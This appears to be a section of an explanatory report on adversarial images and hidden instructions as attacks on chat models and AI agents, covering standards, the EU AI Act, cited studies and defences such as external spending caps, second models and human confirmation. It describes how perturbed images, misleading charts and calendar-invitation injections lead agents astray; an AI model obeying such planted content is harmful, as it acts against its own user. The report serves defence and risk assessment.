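The US standards agency NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI, AI 100-2, whose 2025 edition has a separate part for generative AI (NIST, 2025). Adversarial images for chat models are hard to place in this division because the method comes from research on classifiers, where NIST calls it evasion, but the target is a generative model. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, lists prompt injection and the crafting of adversarial data as separate techniques. Both documents give security teams common terms for describing attacks, but neither requires companies to fix anything.

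Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attacks, and lists "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" among the threats that technical measures must address where appropriate. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts.

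Most of the products discussed here fall outside Article 15 because they aren't high-risk in themselves. These include image search engines, general chat assistants, shopping agents and programs that approve invoices. But a chat model could become part of a high-risk system if a business used it to screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The business or the system's supplier would then have to consider adversarial images.

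The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. The Act uses that term for any deliberate attempt to find dangerous behaviour, so a company could probably comply without testing altered photos.

### Should companies worry about misperception or instructions first?

The argument for prioritising adversarial images is that everything a product does with a picture depends on reading it correctly. If the model mistakes a market for a camera, or a dog for a panda, its reasoning, answer and any action all start from a false premise, and it may give no sign that anything is wrong. A filter for suspicious instructions has nothing to detect, and Nie and colleagues found that more reasoning was not a reliable defence. One image can also fool models from several companies, so a business can't solve the problem just by changing supplier.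 Nie and colleagues conclude that developers should test robustness more rigorously and build better defences, particularly where strangers can supply the images.

Others can reply that an attacker has easier ways to mislead the same products. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) tested 13 recent models as agents that had to read charts on web pages and then take an action. They completed 77.42% of the tasks with normal charts and 43.24% with misleading ones. The attacker only needs to control a chart that the agent will read. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, so the weakness isn't limited to old systems. But a failed task doesn't necessarily benefit an attacker, and the drop doesn't measure how often he could get the agent to take an action of his choice.

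Attacks with hidden instructions also take little effort, and in demonstrations they have already led to stolen data. They can work without a picture. According to The Next Web, the company Miggo Security showed in January 2026 that instructions in calendar invitations could make Gemini act against its user's interests.

The second argument is stronger for agents. Instructions give an attacker more control with less effort, and most measures that limit the damage from them also limit the damage from a misread image. The first argument is more convincing for search engines and products that only describe pictures, because the wrong answer is itself the harm, there is no later action to block, and bug bounties mostly exclude such errors. A company that sets its priorities by what its bounty covers would therefore tend to neglect these products.

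### Designing around a model that misreads pictures

Better encoders and purification are meant to stop the model from making the mistake. The other approach is to assume the model will sometimes make it and limit the consequences. Kotsovinos and Flynn give three principles for Google's agents: each must have well-defined human controllers, its powers must be carefully limited, and people must be able to observe its actions and planning.

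If an agent is allowed to spend up to €100 for its user and its model judges prices from screenshots, an altered image may cause the model to accept a €300 item as within the limit. An ordinary program can prevent this by reading the total from the checkout data and rejecting anything above €100. The perturbation can't affect this check because the program doesn't use the image. The program could also allow payments only to approved sellers, which would help against hidden instructions too.

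Some documents exist only as images, so the company may need a second model to check the first. The two should differ as much as possible, but even quite different encoders can share a weakness. In a preliminary test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, the attack succeeded 82% of the time against a CLIP encoder, 45% against SigLIP and 39% against InternViT. If the tests used the same images, the attack succeeded against both CLIP and InternViT on at least 21% of them (82 + 39 − 100), so a second model would have stopped many of the attacks but not all.

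Human confirmation works particularly well against adversarial images because a person still sees the original content, but the person has to look at the document itself. If the agent shows only its own summary, such as "Approve €90 to Smith Ltd?", the user will probably approve the mistake. A misleading chart is harder to catch this way because it may also mislead the person.

Confirmation also fails if users switch it off or an attacker finds a way around it. In its policy of May 2026, Anthropic said it was working on a broader fix for flaws that let commands bypass Claude Code's request for permission. A spending limit enforced outside the agent would still hold if confirmation were switched off or bypassed. Keeping a copy of every image the agent acted on would also let investigators check later for perturbations or hidden text.

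These measures do little for image search, which has no payments to cap or actions to confirm. A person checking a suspicious photo should also do a text search describing the scene, because a second image search engine may miss the same pages as the first. This happened with the altered ballot picture.
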